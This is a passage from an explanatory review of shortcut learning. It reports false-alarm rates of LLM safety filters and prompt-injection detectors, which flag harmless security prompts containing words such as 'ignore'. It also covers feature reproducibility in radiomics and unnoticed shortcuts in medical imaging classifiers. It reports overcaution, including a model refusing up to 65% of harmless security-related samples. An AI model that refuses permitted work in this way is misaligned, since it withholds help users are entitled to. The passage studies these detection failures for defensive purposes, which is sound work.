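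Current filters do much better on NotInject, a public test of harmless prompts with one, two or three trigger words. The table gives false-alarm rates from *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), with 113 prompts in each column.

| Filter | One trigger word | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.54% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 2.65% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% |

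Granite's false alarms rose from 2 prompts to 12, which is unlikely to be chance. The increases for Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 come from only 4 and 3 prompts, respectively. The columns also contain different prompts, so they may differ in more than the number of trigger words. LLaDA-Guard is the paper's own filter.

False-alarm rates on other tests vary widely. The filter in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* wrongly flagged 4.80% of harmless prompts containing dangerous-sounding words. The filter in *SelfGuard* (2026), which checks images and text together, wrongly flagged 18.35% of harmless inputs with safety-sensitive wording and 6.88% of harmless role-playing prompts. The filter in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) wrongly flagged less than 1.5% of ordinary harmless prompts on average. The filters differ, so these figures do not measure the effect of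 wording alone.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions, and tested them on prompts from inside and outside their own datasets. One detector scored above 0.98 on new prompts from its own dataset, where a score of 1 means catching every attack with no false alarms. Yet it flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so this figure is not an estimate of the detector's false alarm rate in everyday use.

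They retrained the two neural detectors with five seeds and tried every cut-off. No version reached a home score of 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the outside prompts. At the most favourable cut-offs, the three detectors flagged 23% to 28% of these prompts on average. The fault recurred in every training run, so these detectors would have passed a check for agreement between seeds.

Row resampling might have helped with the third detector, a logistic regression on word frequencies. Its features are words, so a developer could recognise the risk if stability selection kept "ignore". But "ignore" is also useful evidence of an attack, and its selection frequency would not show whether the detector can tell an attack from advice about ignoring whitespace. Shire and Kim found that a prompt's resemblance to the structure of an attack mattered most, and a list of single words could miss that.

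Other shortcuts also involve more than one word. A second model in *The Autonomy Tax* refused 3% to 7% of harmless samples with trigger words in ordinary contexts, but 45% to 65% when the text was also about security. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) put five harmless questions into one prompt and found that models trained to resist attacks suppressed questions more the later they appeared. Moving a question to a different position is a simple test for this shortcut.

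Developers can try to stop a classifier from relying on certain words by adding harmless examples to its training data. The dataset for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) includes 155,769 harmless prompts written to match harmful ones in topic and vocabulary. When Shire and Kim added harmless prompts that resembled attacks, false alarms almost disappeared on test prompts written in a similar way but remained common on prompts from public collections, which is a reason to test such filters on prompts from other sources. *GLiGuard* (2026) lists sensitivity to harmless trigger words among its remaining problems.

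### When "reproducible" means something else

A developer might hope to avoid such faults by keeping only reproducible features. Radiomics provides a test of whether this at least improves accuracy. It converts a region of a medical scan, such as a tumour, into numbers that describe its size, shape and texture. *Rethinking feature reproducibility in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2025) measured 1,015 such features in each of four collections of scans.

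Demircioğlu measured every feature on two slices of each tumour, 3 mm above and below the central slice, and counted a feature as reproducible if the two values agreed closely enough across patients. The measure of agreement equals 1 for a perfect match, and Demircioğlu varied the cut-off between 0.60 and 0.95. "Reproducible" here describes a feature's value, not how often a selector picks it. At each cut-off, Demircioğlu trained classifiers on all the features, on only the reproducible ones and on only the rest, using 100 random splits of the patients into training and test sets.

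In the scans of 70 patients with liver metastases, keeping only the reproducible features improved the predictions. In the scans of 190 patients with soft-tissue tumours, the reproducible features gave worse predictions than the ones the filter would have discarded, especially at a cut-off of about 0.75. In the other two collections, filtering was no better than using all the features.

Demircioğlu compares the discarded features to rooms in a house that may contain an elephant. If the elephant moves between two visits, checking a single room doesn't give a reproducible answer, but checking all the rooms still shows whether the elephant is in the house. Similarly, several unreliable features can together hold reliable information, so a filter that judges each feature separately may remove useful information.

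The experiment does not directly test stability selection, because Demircioğlu did not count how often the Lasso selected each feature. A feature that has the same value on both slices may never help the prediction, or it may be a shortcut. If two scanners produce images with different textures, the difference will probably appear on both slices, and the filter will keep the features that measure it.

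Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the discarded features were sound, because the test patients came from the same collections as the training patients. Demircioğlu cites a study by Wennmann and colleagues that used outside data. In that study, the classifier restricted to reproducible features generalised best, but the one with all the features was still more accurate.

### The shortcuts nobody has found

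These cases became known because someone found the shortcut, so they are a biased sample. Researchers who rely on tests on data from other hospitals will tend to find shortcuts that fail there and miss those that work at every hospital. They may also overlook cues that people cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* points to evidence that networks can use such cues in medical images.

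Outside tests can also be too small to reveal a shortcut. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia. A network trained only on Mount Sinai's images scored 0.802 on images from that hospital and 0.756 on the Indiana images, but the difference could have been due to chance. With so few cases, even a true drop of 0.08 would have been statistically significant only about half the time. The lack of a clear drop is therefore weak evidence that the network had no shortcut.

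Researchers also seldom measure reliance directly. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) notes that studies of bias in fetal ultrasound classifiers have mainly compared performance between groups of patients, which does not show whether a classifier uses the suspected feature. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends changing the suspected feature directly. Of the hospital studies described here, only DeGrave and colleagues' made such changes for individual images.

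Systematic searches could make finding shortcuts less dependent on luck. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) used a partly automated method to find shortcuts in four medical datasets and reduce classifiers' reliance on them. But these datasets contained known or planted artefacts, so the results don't show how common shortcuts are in other classifiers.

The number of classifiers in use is uncertain. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts* reports that several hospitals had installed the COVID-19 classifier COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought that clinical use of such classifiers was rare or nonexistent, but complete records were not available. To estimate how many shortcuts go unnoticed, researchers would need to run the same tests on a random sample of classifiers in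 use, which none of these studies did.
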